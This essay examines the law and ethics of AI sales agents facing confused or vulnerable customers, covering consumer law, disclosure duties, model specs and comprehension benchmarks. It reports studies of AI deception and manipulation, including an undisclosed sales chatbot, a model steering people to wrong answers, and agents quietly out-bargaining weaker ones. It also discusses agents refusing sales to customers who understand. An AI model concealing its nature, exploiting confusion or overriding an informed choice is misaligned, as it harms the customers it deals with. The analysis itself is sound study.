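### Average and vulnerable consumers in the European Union

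EU law usually judges a sales practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, whom the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 describes as reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Courts instead consider the average member of a clearly identifiable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's decisions, the group is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably foresee this. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has a similar test, but it also counts vulnerability caused by a person's circumstances.

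These tests suit an advertisement, which is the same for everyone who sees it. They are harder to apply to a conversation, because an agent can respond differently to each person. If the customer has just asked twice about her meter, the agent has information about her that no advertiser would have, so it makes little sense to ask only how an average customer would have understood the call.

The EU's AI Act focuses more on the individual. Article 5(1)(b), in force since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that the developer intended it. The maximum fine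 is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

The ban probably wouldn't cover the energy call. A £150 fee may be too small to count as significant harm, and simple confusion about who is calling isn't on the list of vulnerabilities. Weak command of a language isn't on the list either, although it might count as part of a migrant's social situation, which is. The ban would much more clearly cover an agent that targeted people with dementia and sold them expensive loans.

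Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required developers to design AI systems that tell people clearly, no later than the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The exception is when this would be obvious to someone reasonably well informed and observant. This exception also relies on an average person, and what is obvious to such a person may not be obvious to someone who has had a stroke. However, under a recital, which helps courts interpret the law, developers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Thongbue Wongbandue had an "AI" label in front of him throughout his conversations and still didn't know he was talking to an AI, so a developer that cares about people like him should also have the agent answer truthfully whenever they ask whether it is one.

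A separate EU rule for financial services sold at a distance may do more to help confused customers. Since June 2026, customers dealing with a chatbot or similar tool have had the right to ask for a human before they sign.

### The position in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges whether a practice is deceptive by its effect on a reasonable consumer, or on a reasonable member of the group a business is targeting. For financial products, a 2010 federal law also prohibits "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding of a product's material risks, costs or conditions. Few laws address the problem so directly. The federal agency that enforces this law has cut back sharply since 2025, but state attorneys general can enforce it too.

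Courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a federal appeals court described this as a contract in which one party lacks a meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other.

In California, if a business negotiates certain kinds of contract, including many consumer loans and home leases, mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean, it must give the customer a translation before they sign. An agent that switches to Spanish to help a customer could therefore create a duty to translate the whole contract.

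### Telstra and Optus

The most instructive cases come from Australia, where two phone companies paid large penalties for selling contracts to people who did not understand them. The consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), brought both cases.

| | Telstra (2021) | Optus (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the sales | January 2016 to August 2018 | August 2019 to July 2023 |
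| Customers | 108 Indigenous people | More than 400 people, many of them Indigenous |
| Stores | 5 | 16 |
| Signs that staff had | English as a second or third language, difficulty with written contracts, income from benefits | Learning difficulties or reduced cognitive capacity, limited English, no Optus coverage at home |
| Penalty | A$50 million | A$100 million |

Telstra's staff signed people up for several contracts at once without properly explaining how much they could owe. Staff in three of the stores told some customers that devices were free. The average debt was more than A$7,400. One customer was afraid of going to jail for not paying, and another used retirement savings to pay.

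Staff also manipulated credit checks, for example by recording unemployed customers as employed. Someone who does this usually knows that the customer has no job, so it is hard to believe that staff had missed the signs. Many customers probably said yes when staff offered them the contracts, but earlier research on gratuitous concurrence suggests that some may have done so only to be cooperative.

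Optus's staff pressed people to buy phones and accessories that they didn't want, couldn't afford or couldn't use. Staff didn't explain the terms in a way these customers could understand. Some customers lived where Optus had no coverage, which staff could have found out by checking their addresses. Optus pursued some customers for the debts even after it had begun to investigate the sales.

In both cases, managers made things worse by acting slowly. Telstra's senior executives did not know about the sales at first, but they failed to stop them quickly once they found out. Optus's senior managers knew about weaknesses in the company's systems and didn't fix them. A business that uses an AI agent can keep a transcript of every conversation, so its managers would find it harder to claim they didn't know.

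Telstra's penalty was about A$463,000 per customer, more than 60 times the average debt. Courts set penalties high enough to deter other companies, so that a business can't treat them as a normal cost of selling. But both companies admitted breaking the law and agreed on their penalties with the ACCC before the Federal Court approved them, so the cases don't show how a court would rule if a company insisted that its staff had noticed nothing.

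Both companies admitted unconscionable conduct, which the Australian Consumer Law prohibits in trade. Courts applying that law can consider whether the customer could understand the documents and whether the seller used pressure or unfair tactics. They can also consider a system of conduct, such as an agent following the same script on 100,000 calls, and find it unconscionable without identifying any particular person it harmed.

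### What must the stronger party have known?

The statute draws on an older rule against unconscionable bargains, which the High Court of Australia explained in *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983). Giovanni and Cesira Amadio were Italian migrants aged 76 and 71 who had limited English. Their son Vincenzo ran a building company that owed the bank money. He asked them to mortgage their property to support the company, and they believed their liability would be limited to A$50,000 and six months.

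A bank manager brought the documents to the Amadios' home. When Mr Amadio mentioned six months, the manager told him there was no time limit. He didn't tell them that the amount was also unlimited, or that the company was in serious financial trouble. The Amadios signed. The company failed, and the bank demanded almost A$240,000 from them.

The High Court set the whole transaction aside. Under the leading judgments, a customer must show that she was at a special disadvantage, meaning one that seriously affected her ability to judge her own interests, and that this was evident enough to the stronger party to make it unfair to accept her agreement. The stronger party must then show that the bargain was fair, just and reasonable.

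The bank manager knew that the Amadios were elderly and had limited English, and he had just heard them get an important term wrong. Justice Mason held that it was enough for the bank to know facts that would have made any reasonable person see the possibility that the Amadios were at a disadvantage, even if the bank wasn't certain of it.

By that standard, the energy supplier would be in legal difficulty if a person had made the call. A caller who hears "Thursday, I'm in all day" in answer to a question about a start date ought to see that the customer might have misunderstood. But she might only have been mistaken about who was calling, and it is doubtful that a passing mistake counts as a special disadvantage. Dementia or very weak English would count more easily.

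The High Court later took a narrower view. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), a gambler who had lost A$20.5 million argued that a casino had exploited his addiction. The court rejected his claim, holding that a business is liable only if it actually knew of the customer's disadvantage or deliberately avoided finding out. Indifference isn't enough under this older rule, although the consumer statute can apply more broadly.

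In *Stubbings v Jams 2* (2022), the lenders' solicitor arranged loans that depended on a guarantee from an unemployed man with no income. The solicitor deliberately avoided asking about the man's finances and relied on certificates stating that the man had received legal and financial advice. The High Court found this unconscionable and held the lenders responsible for what their solicitor knew. A supplier that keeps only a record that the customer "confirmed understanding" is relying on very similar evidence.

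### Does a business know what its AI agent heard?

If liability depends on what a business knew, it matters whether the business counts as knowing what a customer told its AI agent. Under CONC 2.10, a lender's knowledge and suspicions include those of its employees, agents and "any others who act on behalf of the firm". An AI system isn't an agent in the legal sense, which means a person or company with authority to act for someone else. "Any others" might include an AI system, but the FCA wrote this guidance in 2014 and presumably had people in mind. No British court appears to have settled the question.

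In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms that use agentic AI that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the regulator is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start moving money or arranging borrowing. The reminder makes clear who is responsible for what an agent does, but not whether the firm counts as knowing what the agent was told.

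If the agent writes "customer may think this is about her meter" on the account, the supplier has a record of the possible misunderstanding and can't credibly deny knowing about it. It can't credibly deny knowing if an employee reads the transcript, either.

The case is harder when the words are in the transcript but neither the agent nor any employee recognised what they meant. On a strict view, nobody knew that the woman was confused. But that argument should fail where a business is responsible for what it *ought* to have known, as with debt collection under CONC 7.10, because the business had the words and a competent employee would have understood them.

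The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows how courts might approach the problem. Two trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the platform. The platform's owner reversed the trades and argued that the other side must have known they were a mistake. The Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the software, and ruled against the platform's owner.

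Under that approach, the supplier in the energy call would usually escape responsibility, because the programmer had never heard of this customer. But the court was considering deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. A language model responds to what each customer tells it in ways that nobody wrote in advance. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. His test suits AI agents better, because under it a business can't escape responsibility by replacing a salesman who would have noticed the confusion with software that doesn't.

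Treating everything in a transcript as knowledge might lead a business to prefer an agent that records as little as possible and never writes down a doubt. The reasoning in *Stubbings* discourages this, since a court may treat the use of a system designed not to detect problems as deliberate ignorance. Until the law is clearer, a supplier is safest assuming that it knows whatever a competent employee would have noticed on the call.

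Customers are also starting to use agents of their own. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) reports that one in five UK adults is already open to letting AI make decisions for them. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by the four regulators in Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, covers how existing law applies to these personal agents. If a customer's agent accepts a tariff with an exit fee she has never heard of, a business could argue that her agent's understanding counts as hers, even though many businesses would like to avoid having their own agents' understanding attributed to them.

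### Do protective rules shut people out?

A common objection to these rules is that they harm the people they are meant to protect. If a sale to a confused customer can lead to a refund, a complaint or a fine, a cautious business may stop selling to anyone who seems likely to be confused.

A supplier can have a financial incentive to refuse a whole group of customers. Suppose it earns £40 from each sale but loses £1,000 whenever it sells to someone who hasn't understood. Selling is profitable only if fewer than 4% of customers fail to understand. If 5% of people over 80 fail to understand, the supplier would make more money by refusing everyone over 80, including the 95% who would have understood.

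Checking whether customers understand can change that calculation. In the example, 50 of every 1,000 people over 80 wouldn't understand. If the agent asks everyone to explain the exit fee, and this identifies 40 of the 50, it can explain the fee to them again. Even if it sells to none of them, only 10 of the other 960 sales will go wrong, or about 1%, which makes selling to this age group profitable again. The example ignores false alarms, but it suggests that regulators should give businesses credit for checking well, because if they only punish bad outcomes, refusing people may be cheaper than helping them.

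The law also limits when lenders and other businesses can refuse customers. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires businesses to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers. Turning away everyone over 80, or everyone with a foreign accent, could be unlawful discrimination.

People may also value a deal that looks bad to an outsider. In *ASIC v Kobelt* (2019), the High Court of Australia considered a shopkeeper in a remote part of South Australia who gave credit to Aboriginal customers. The customers handed over their bank cards and PINs, and he withdrew most of their income when it arrived. By four votes to three, the court held that this wasn't unconscionable, partly because the customers understood the basic arrangement and many valued it. The dissenting judges thought he had taken advantage of people with few alternatives, even though they understood the arrangement and agreed to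 it willingly.

Wrongful refusals are also harder to detect than wrongful sales. A customer with a debt she doesn't understand may eventually complain, or her daughter may, but someone who never received an offer has no bill to prompt a complaint. A supplier that wants to know whether its agent is excluding people has to count refusals and abandoned calls itself and compare them across age groups and languages.

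## What does an agent owe the other person when its principal gains from the confusion?

A supplier can profit from a customer's confusion without anyone telling a lie. A customer who hasn't noticed the exit fee won't object to it, and one who thinks she is booking a meter visit won't ask whether another supplier is cheaper. The law discourages suppliers from exploiting this but leaves gaps, so when the developer and the supplier write the agent's instructions before the call, they have to decide for themselves what it should do.

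An agent works for its principal, and no supplier would pay for one that argued the customer's side. The agent may present the tariff attractively, and it needn't reveal the lowest price the supplier would have accepted. But does its loyalty extend to keeping quiet about the customer's mistake?

Xueming Luo and colleagues reported in 2019 on a field experiment in which a Chinese financial company phoned more than 6,200 customers to offer them loans. A voice chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as well as the company's proficient staff. When it disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%. The customers may have understood the loan, but most of the chatbot's sales depended on their not knowing that a chatbot was calling.

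### Three views of the agent's duty

On the least demanding view, the agent must not deceive the customer but needn't correct her. In *On Duties* (44 BC), Cicero imagines a merchant who reaches Rhodes with grain during a famine and knows that more ships are close behind. If he tells the buyers, the price will fall. Cicero has the Stoic philosopher Diogenes of Babylon defend the merchant's silence, on the grounds that not telling people something is different from hiding it. Modern defenders add that merchants would have little reason to find things out if they had to share whatever they learned. The view also suits software, because a reviewer can search a transcript for false statements more easily than for missed chances to help.

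Cicero himself thought the merchant should speak up. The grain buyers at least know what they are buying and for how much, while the woman on the phone may not. On a more demanding view, the agent should therefore correct any misunderstanding it knows of about its own role or about a material term, meaning one that could reasonably change her decision. People should respect an agreement because both sides accepted the same terms, which hasn't happened if she thinks the £150 is a joining fee.

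English judges made a similar distinction in *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer, thinking they were old. The farmer could stay silent if the trainer was only mistaken about the oats' age. But there was no contract if the farmer knew the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats. By analogy, the agent could keep quiet about a rival's cheaper tariff but would have to correct her mistake about the fee.

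The most demanding view comes from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argued that people's special duties to their children, friends and clients come from the vulnerability of those they owe them to. The usual explanation is that people took these duties on, for example by making a promise. On Goodin's view, if one person's interests depend on what another chooses to do, the second person has a responsibility to protect those interests, and the more difference he can make, the stronger that responsibility is. The agent can therefore owe the woman something even if she isn't its client.

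On the phone, the customer depends on the agent for nearly everything she knows about the offer. She would depend on it much less with the terms in front of her and her daughter beside her. Goodin thought a relationship was most open to exploitation when power is unequal and the weaker person needs something vital that she can get only from the stronger one, who is free to withhold it. A customer with a dozen suppliers to choose from isn't in that position, but she will think she is if she wrongly believes her electricity will go off tonight unless she agrees. That belief also leaves her open to exploitation. An agent that followed Goodin would look for confusion the customer hadn't revealed, slow down and suggest independent advice.

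Goodin's principle covers too much if taken literally. A café owner is vulnerable to a rival's lower prices, but the rival surely has no duty to charge more. The supplier also depends on its agent, so the agent would owe duties to both sides, with no exact way to weigh them. The principle works better as a guide to how hard the agent should try than as a list of what it must tell the other person.

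### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Lawyers have come closest to working out an answer. They serve one side and often deal with someone on the other side who has no lawyer and may not understand what is happening. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules for these situations, and US states adopt them with their own changes.

Under the version of Rule 4.1 in Missouri Courts' *Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985), lawyers must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. They must also disclose a material fact if their silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless confidentiality prevents it. Otherwise, they generally have no duty to volunteer facts to the other side.

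That sounds like the merchant's rule, but it prohibits more than outright lies. According to the comment in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, a lawyer can also misrepresent something by affirming another person's statement that the lawyer knows is false, by telling a misleading half-truth, or by an omission that amounts to a false statement.

The rule leaves room for bluffing. Todd, writing for the D.C. Bar, cites an ABA opinion that remarks about a side's negotiating goals or willingness to compromise ordinarily aren't material facts, because the other side shouldn't rely on them. "We couldn't possibly go below £150" might pass as a bluff between lawyers, but a confused customer could easily believe it and may not know she is negotiating.

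Rule 4.3 covers how lawyers deal with people who have no lawyer. Under Missouri Courts' *Dealing with Unrepresented Person* (1985), a lawyer must not state or imply that he is disinterested. If he knows or reasonably should know that the person misunderstands his role, he must "make reasonable efforts to correct the misunderstanding".

The comment in the Florida Bar's *R. Regul. Fl. Bar 4-4.3* explains that an inexperienced person might take a lawyer for a neutral authority on the law. The lawyer will therefore typically need to say who his client is and, where necessary, that the client's interests are opposed to the person's. In Minnesota, he must state clearly that these interests are adverse (Humiston, 2022). He may then go on negotiating with the person.

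But if their interests might conflict, the only advice he can give her under the D.C. Bar's *Rule 4.3* is to get a lawyer. In 1998 Oklahoma's Supreme Court found that a creditor's lawyer had broken the state's version of the rule by advising the debtor.

For the energy call, a fair equivalent would be, "I'm an AI assistant, and I work for the supplier. The supplier makes money if you take this plan, so you may want to compare it with other plans." Once the agent has told her that, it can try to sell her the plan.

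Rule 4.3 covers mistakes about the lawyer's role but not about the terms of a deal. In a 1986 informal opinion, the ABA said that a lawyer who notices that the other side's lawyer has accidentally left an agreed term out of a contract should point it out. The lawyer doesn't need the client's permission, because the client has no right to profit from the mistake.

These rules still permit silence like that of the defence lawyers in *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), a notorious Minnesota case. David Spaulding, a young man, was suing over injuries from a 1956 car accident when a doctor working for the defence found a life-threatening swelling of his aorta that his own doctors had missed. The defence lawyers did not tell him and settled for $6,500. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed a judge to set the settlement aside, because Spaulding had been a minor and the court that approved it had not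 known about the swelling. But the Supreme Court accepted that the lawyers had no duty to tell him during the negotiations.

Spaulding knew whom the lawyers worked for and what the settlement said, so a duty to correct mistakes about role and terms would not have helped him. Goodin's principle would have required the lawyers to disclose what only their side knew, because his life depended on it. The case is a strong reason to think that such dependence matters.

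### Where an AI agent isn't like a lawyer

If a client tells a lawyer to exploit an old man's confusion, she can refuse or withdraw, and if she goes along with it, a disciplinary body can punish her, even by taking away her licence. The supplier's agent has no licence to lose, and the supplier can quickly rewrite its instructions. Any duty therefore has to bind the supplier and the developer to have any effect.

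Lawyers also have a justification for silence that the sales agent lacks. They must protect clients' confidences, partly why they keep quiet, and they work in a system where each side normally has its own advocate. Here the exit fee isn't confidential and the woman has no advocate. It would be absurd to tell her to hire a lawyer over a £150 fee, but the agent could point her to a free advice service or a comparison site.

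She is also more likely to misunderstand an AI agent's role. Most people know roughly what the other side's lawyer is there to do. But someone who uses a chatbot every morning to help with her letters may find that the supplier's agent has the same helpful manner in the afternoon, and possibly the same underlying model, and assume that it is on her side too.

Scale also matters. A lawyer who lets one mistake pass wrongs one person, but an agent that lets the same mistake pass on every call is carrying out a policy, whether or not anyone at the supplier chose it.

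### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, the "developer" is a business that builds on the model, and the "user" is the person who talks to the resulting product, such as a shop's customer. The woman on the energy call would be a user, and the supplier would be the developer, whose instructions would outrank hers.

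By default, models following that version should not mislead users, developers or third parties. It counts deliberately withholding information as lying if this would materially change "the user's understanding of the truth", but that clause doesn't mention third parties. Suppose a man's personal assistant messages an elderly stranger about her piano, and she seems to think that his £90 offer is only a deposit. The assistant may not lie to her, but it is unclear whether it may leave her mistake uncorrected. An equally confused customer using a company's chatbot would have clearer protection.

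The protection is also only a default that a business could explicitly override, though OpenAI warned that using a model to mislead people might violate its usage policies. In the same version, OpenAI told models not to act as enforcers of law or morality. That shouldn't stop an agent from correcting a mistake about its own offer, which doesn't require policing anybody.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. The version it published on 29 October 2026 has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes following relevant professional norms and attending to the circumstances of "those affected", a phrase broad enough to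 include the woman with the piano.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change partly to models' need for good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A good example is a customer who thinks a sales call is about her meter, since few sales scripts cover that misunderstanding.

But a supplier's script may still take precedence over those values when they conflict. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the order of authority essentially unchanged. In the 2025 version, OpenAI used the section on controlling side effects to ask models to limit disruption to non-users. Mowshowitz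 noted that OpenAI had since moved this section from the level that nobody can override to one that users can. He regretted the move, although it may make little practical difference.

Anthropic addresses bargaining more directly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It expects Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests. It also bars businesses from having Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. This clearly rules out lying, but "considerate" could mean anything from using a polite tone to explaining the exit fee again.

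### What happens when AI bargains with people

There is little direct evidence on AI agents bargaining with people who struggle to follow them. Researchers mostly study ordinary adults or models bargaining with each other, and it would be hard to get ethical approval for an experiment in which an agent took money from people with dementia.

A 2025 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came fairly close to this situation. It paid volunteers for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The model was more persuasive than the humans, who were also paid for succeeding, for both right and wrong answers. Volunteers whom it steered towards wrong answers scored lower and earned less. People who understood the questions less well would presumably have been even easier to mislead, but the study didn't test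 this.

In Project Deal, which Anthropic described in April 2026, Claude models bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, with agents bargaining on both sides. People with the stronger model got better deals, and those with the weaker one didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse. They were trading with colleagues for small sums. If staff at an AI company couldn't tell, a confused customer probably couldn't either, so a supplier shouldn't treat an absence of complaints as evidence that its agent is treating people fairly.

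### Does correcting her treat her like a child?

John Stuart Mill's defense of warnings is one answer to people who would find it condescending for an agent to decide that an adult has misunderstood and correct her. Mill strongly disliked paternalism, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he saw nothing wrong with warning a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there was no time for a warning, he thought an official could pull the man back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge was merely risky, the official should warn him and let him choose, unless he was a child, delirious or otherwise unable to think it over.

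Explaining the exit fee is a warning of this kind, and she can still take the tariff. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the current Model Spec similarly says that a model can point out consequences a user has overlooked, but shouldn't treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made.

The objection is stronger against an agent that thinks a tariff is bad for her and so refuses to sell it to her, even though she understands it. A developer following Goodin's principle could be tempted to build that agent. If she has the capacity to decide, the agent should raise its concern once and then accept her answer.

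### Is it unfair to the supplier?

The supplier pays for the agent and might reasonably ask why it should lose sales to a competitor whose agent keeps quiet. Suppose explaining the fee properly costs it 25 sales at £40 each, or £1,000. Apart from a few people who lose patience and hang up, those customers didn't want the plan once they knew what it was, so the supplier could have made that money only by leaving them mistaken.

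An agent that corrects the other person's confusion can still stay silent about the supplier's margins, its lowest acceptable price and its rivals' offers. Lawyers owe their clients far more loyalty than a sales agent owes an energy company, yet they still have to correct a stranger who misunderstands their role.

The worry about competitors is more serious. A company whose sales fell by 80% when its chatbot identified itself would be under pressure to stop identifying it, and even a well-meaning company would probably give in before long. That is a reason for regulators to apply the same rule to every supplier rather than let all of them exploit the mistake.

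### What if the agent isn't sure?

An agent will usually have only a hint that the other person has misunderstood, and most hints are false alarms. A hint therefore obliges the agent only to ask, since an agent that had to correct every possible misunderstanding would be insufferable. Asking the other person what they think the call is about takes a few seconds and does no harm if they understood all along.

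The lawyers' standard of "knows or reasonably should know" also stops a supplier from benefiting from an agent that never asks. Humiston points out that the test is objective, so a lawyer who should have noticed can't excuse himself by saying he didn't. For an AI agent, the natural comparison is again a competent human employee.

The supplier can also know things that no single call reveals. If its transcripts show that 600 of 10,000 customers mistook the £150 for a joining fee, the supplier knows that the script misleads people, even if the agent can't tell which customer will misunderstand it next.

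### Three versions of the energy call

The table applies each view to a woman who is briefly confused, one who hasn't noticed the exit fee, and one who doesn't know who is calling.

| View | Briefly muddled | Has missed the exit fee | Doesn't know who is calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't deceive | Answer her questions truthfully | May move on if it stated the fee clearly, but can't confirm her mistake | Give a true answer if she asks |
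| Correct known mistakes | Say again who is calling and why | Explain the fee before she agrees | Correct her before going any further |
| Duty grows with dependence | Also make sure the muddle has passed | Also check that she has understood, and ask whether she might move | Also tell her whom to ring about the meter |

In the first version, the phone wakes her from a nap. She says "yes, yes", asks about the meter, and a minute later says, "Oh, you're selling something. Go on, then." The three views hardly differ here. Under each, the agent may not count the sleepy "yes, yes" as an order, because that would give its own principal a false report.

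In the second version, she knows that an energy supplier is offering her a tariff, but says, "And I can leave whenever I like, so there's no harm in it." An agent that replies "Exactly, shall we get you started?" has affirmed something false, which would be misrepresentation even under the lawyers' truthfulness rule. Once she has said this, the agent can hardly carry on honestly without mentioning the £150. The views differ only if she keeps the mistake to herself. Under the least demanding view, the agent may then take the order. If the agent must correct mistakes it knows or should know about, it would have to act on any clear hint, such as a remark about moving in with her daughter in the spring. Under Goodin's principle, it should check even without a hint, because £150 matters to her and she has nobody else to ask.

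The third version is the hardest for the least demanding view to handle. If she asks "Is this about my meter?", the agent has to say no. But if she never asks, and answers a question about the start date with "Thursday, I'm in all day," a strict reading of the view lets the agent book her in, because it introduced itself truthfully and hasn't lied since. That can't be right when she has agreed to a visit and not to a tariff. A supplier should therefore probably accept at least a duty to correct known mistakes about the agent's role and the terms, and the more she depends on the agent, the more actively it should generally look for such mistakes.

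Suppose the agent does all this, and the customer now knows who is calling, can explain the fee, and has worked out that moving in the spring will cost her £150. She still wants the tariff because she isn't convinced she'll like living with her daughter. On all three views, the agent should sell it to her.

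## How could comprehension-checking be tested?

To test whether its agent corrects customers' mistakes, a supplier needs some source besides the transcript that shows what each customer believed. In a transcript, a "yes" from a customer who has misunderstood looks the same as a "yes" from one who has understood.

### Five things to measure

1. Detection: how many of the people who have misunderstood does the agent notice?
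2. Needless checks: how many of the people who have understood does it check anyway?
3. Comprehension: can people explain the offer afterwards better than if the agent had not checked?
4. Decisions: do more people make the choice that suits them?
5. Cost: how much time do the checks take, and how many people feel talked down to?

A good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of a good result on the others. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial with heart patients about to have an X-ray of their arteries. Patients who could ask a GPT-3 chatbot questions understood the risks much better than those who had the usual talk with a doctor, but the two groups were about equally satisfied, so a satisfaction survey alone would have missed the benefit. Better results can also come with worse understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*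 (2026), people who wrote software with a coding agent got more done than people who used a chatbot, but understood their own code less well.

Comprehension includes both recalling facts and drawing conclusions from them. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, people answered about 90% of factual questions about a study correctly, but only 35% correctly answered the one question that required them to draw a conclusion. It made no difference whether they had watched a video or read a form. This is weak evidence, since it rests on a single question that may simply have been hard. Still, a test that asks only factual questions, such as "How much is the exit fee?", would probably make an agent look better than it is.

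### Why not count the questions?

The number of check questions an agent asks is easy to count but is a poor measure of how well it checks comprehension. "Does that make sense?" would score as much as asking the person to explain the fee, and it takes a fraction of the time. A developer who trained an agent to raise its count would soon have one that asked it after every sentence. An agent would also score lower if it heard "Thursday, I'm in all day", realised that the person wrongly expected a visit, and said straight away that nobody was coming instead of asking a check question.

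Counting how often an agent checks comprehension can give credit for questions that don't show whether the person understood. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* examined what chatbots wrote about common cancer operations and found only one response that came close to checking the patient's understanding. ChatGPT asked whether the user wanted help understanding a pathology result. That would count as a check, but a patient who answered "no, thanks" might have understood nothing.

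A better method is to score the agent against a list of what it has to put right. *When and What to Ask* (2026) took questions with known answers and either removed a necessary detail or inserted a confident false claim. For each question, it listed every point a model must ask about or correct before answering. A list for the energy call might have three points: the call isn't about the meter, the caller works for a supplier, and the £150 is due only if she leaves within 12 months. An agent that asked ten questions but settled none of these points would score zero.

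*XYBench* (2026) contains 8,115 requests that rest on a misconception, such as asking how to hammer in a screw. A good reply has to address the person's real goal, which is to fasten something. These two benchmarks come closer to the problem than RIFTS because their users are mistaken rather than unclear. But the mistake is visible in the user's message and isn't about anything the model has told them, so neither benchmark tests whether an agent can detect misunderstanding in a customer who says only "yes, yes".

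### DischargeBench

The tests most similar to the energy call involve patients about to leave hospital. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) has language models explain discharge instructions to simulated patients played by another language model. Its 320 cases are based on real, anonymised hospital records. The patients vary in education, health literacy (high or low) and memory of their medical history (poor, partial or accurate). Each also has one of five personalities: neutral, anxious, distrustful, conscientious or inclined to play things down. A further model corrects the patient if it slips out of character and decides when the session is over.

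The simulated patient then answers six open questions on subjects such as its diagnosis, its new medicines and when to return to hospital. Before it answers, the researchers delete the medical details from its instructions, so its answers have to come from the conversation. A judge, also a language model, scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0.

GPT-5.5 did best of the eight models tested, with an average comprehension score of 0.72. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, did worst, with 0.42. The patient's personality also made a large difference. All eight models did worst with distrustful patients and second worst with anxious ones. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 0.80 with neutral patients but only 0.53 with distrustful ones.

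The low scores with distrustful patients came mostly from patients who couldn't restate their diagnosis. Perhaps the models explained the diagnosis badly when patients kept challenging them. But a simulated patient told to distrust its doctor might also refuse to accept a diagnosis it understands. To tell these apart, a human tester could ask, "What does the doctor think is wrong, even if you disagree?"

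Ratings of the conversation would not have revealed most of these problems. The judge gave every GPT-5 model at least 4.87 out of 5 for clarity, responsiveness and clinical relevance, but their patients' comprehension scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.72.

Jang and colleagues compared the judge's marks with physicians' marks to find out how far they could trust the judge. The table uses kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

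| What they marked | Agreement between physicians | Agreement between judge and physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model covered each topic | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Whether the patient's answers were right | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Whether the model's claims matched the hospital record | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Whether the claims were medically appropriate | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The judge is usable but clearly worse than a second physician, particularly at marking comprehension, and the comprehension figures come from only 25 cases. Physicians also talked to 48 of the simulated patients and, for every trait, rated them convincing at least 91% of the time. These results don't show that real patients would understand as much as the simulated ones, or misunderstand the same things.

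There are two reasons to doubt this. The simulated patient answers with the whole conversation in front of it, so it can't forget anything, and the "poor memory" setting covers only its medical history. Difficult language also doesn't seem to reduce its comprehension much. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the hardest explanations, at a US tenth-grade reading level, yet its patients had the second-best comprehension, though that may be because it also covered more topics than most.

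Jang and colleagues left out patients with psychiatric or cognitive conditions and assumed that everyone speaks fluent English. They present the benchmark as a screening step before tests with people, which seems the right use for it.

### DischargeSim and NoteAid

An earlier benchmark, *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), used 49 hospital records to test 18 models. GPT-4o-mini played the patients, who varied in education, health literacy and emotional style. After each conversation, the patient took a ten-question multiple-choice exam written by clinical experts.

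Simulated patients taught by GPT-5-mini got 85% of the questions right. Those taught by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model that scored 1.5 out of 5 for its language, still got 53%. Much of that 53% probably came from the patient model guessing well or already knowing medicine, rather than from the teaching. Multiple-choice questions make it easier to score this way because the right answer is on the page, whereas DischargeBench's patients have to produce it themselves.

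Two clinicians also compared these conversations in pairs, choosing the better one in each. They agreed with each other 86% of the time (kappa 0.72), and the automatic judge agreed with them 80% of the time (kappa 0.59). This comparison too measures how good the conversations look to experts.

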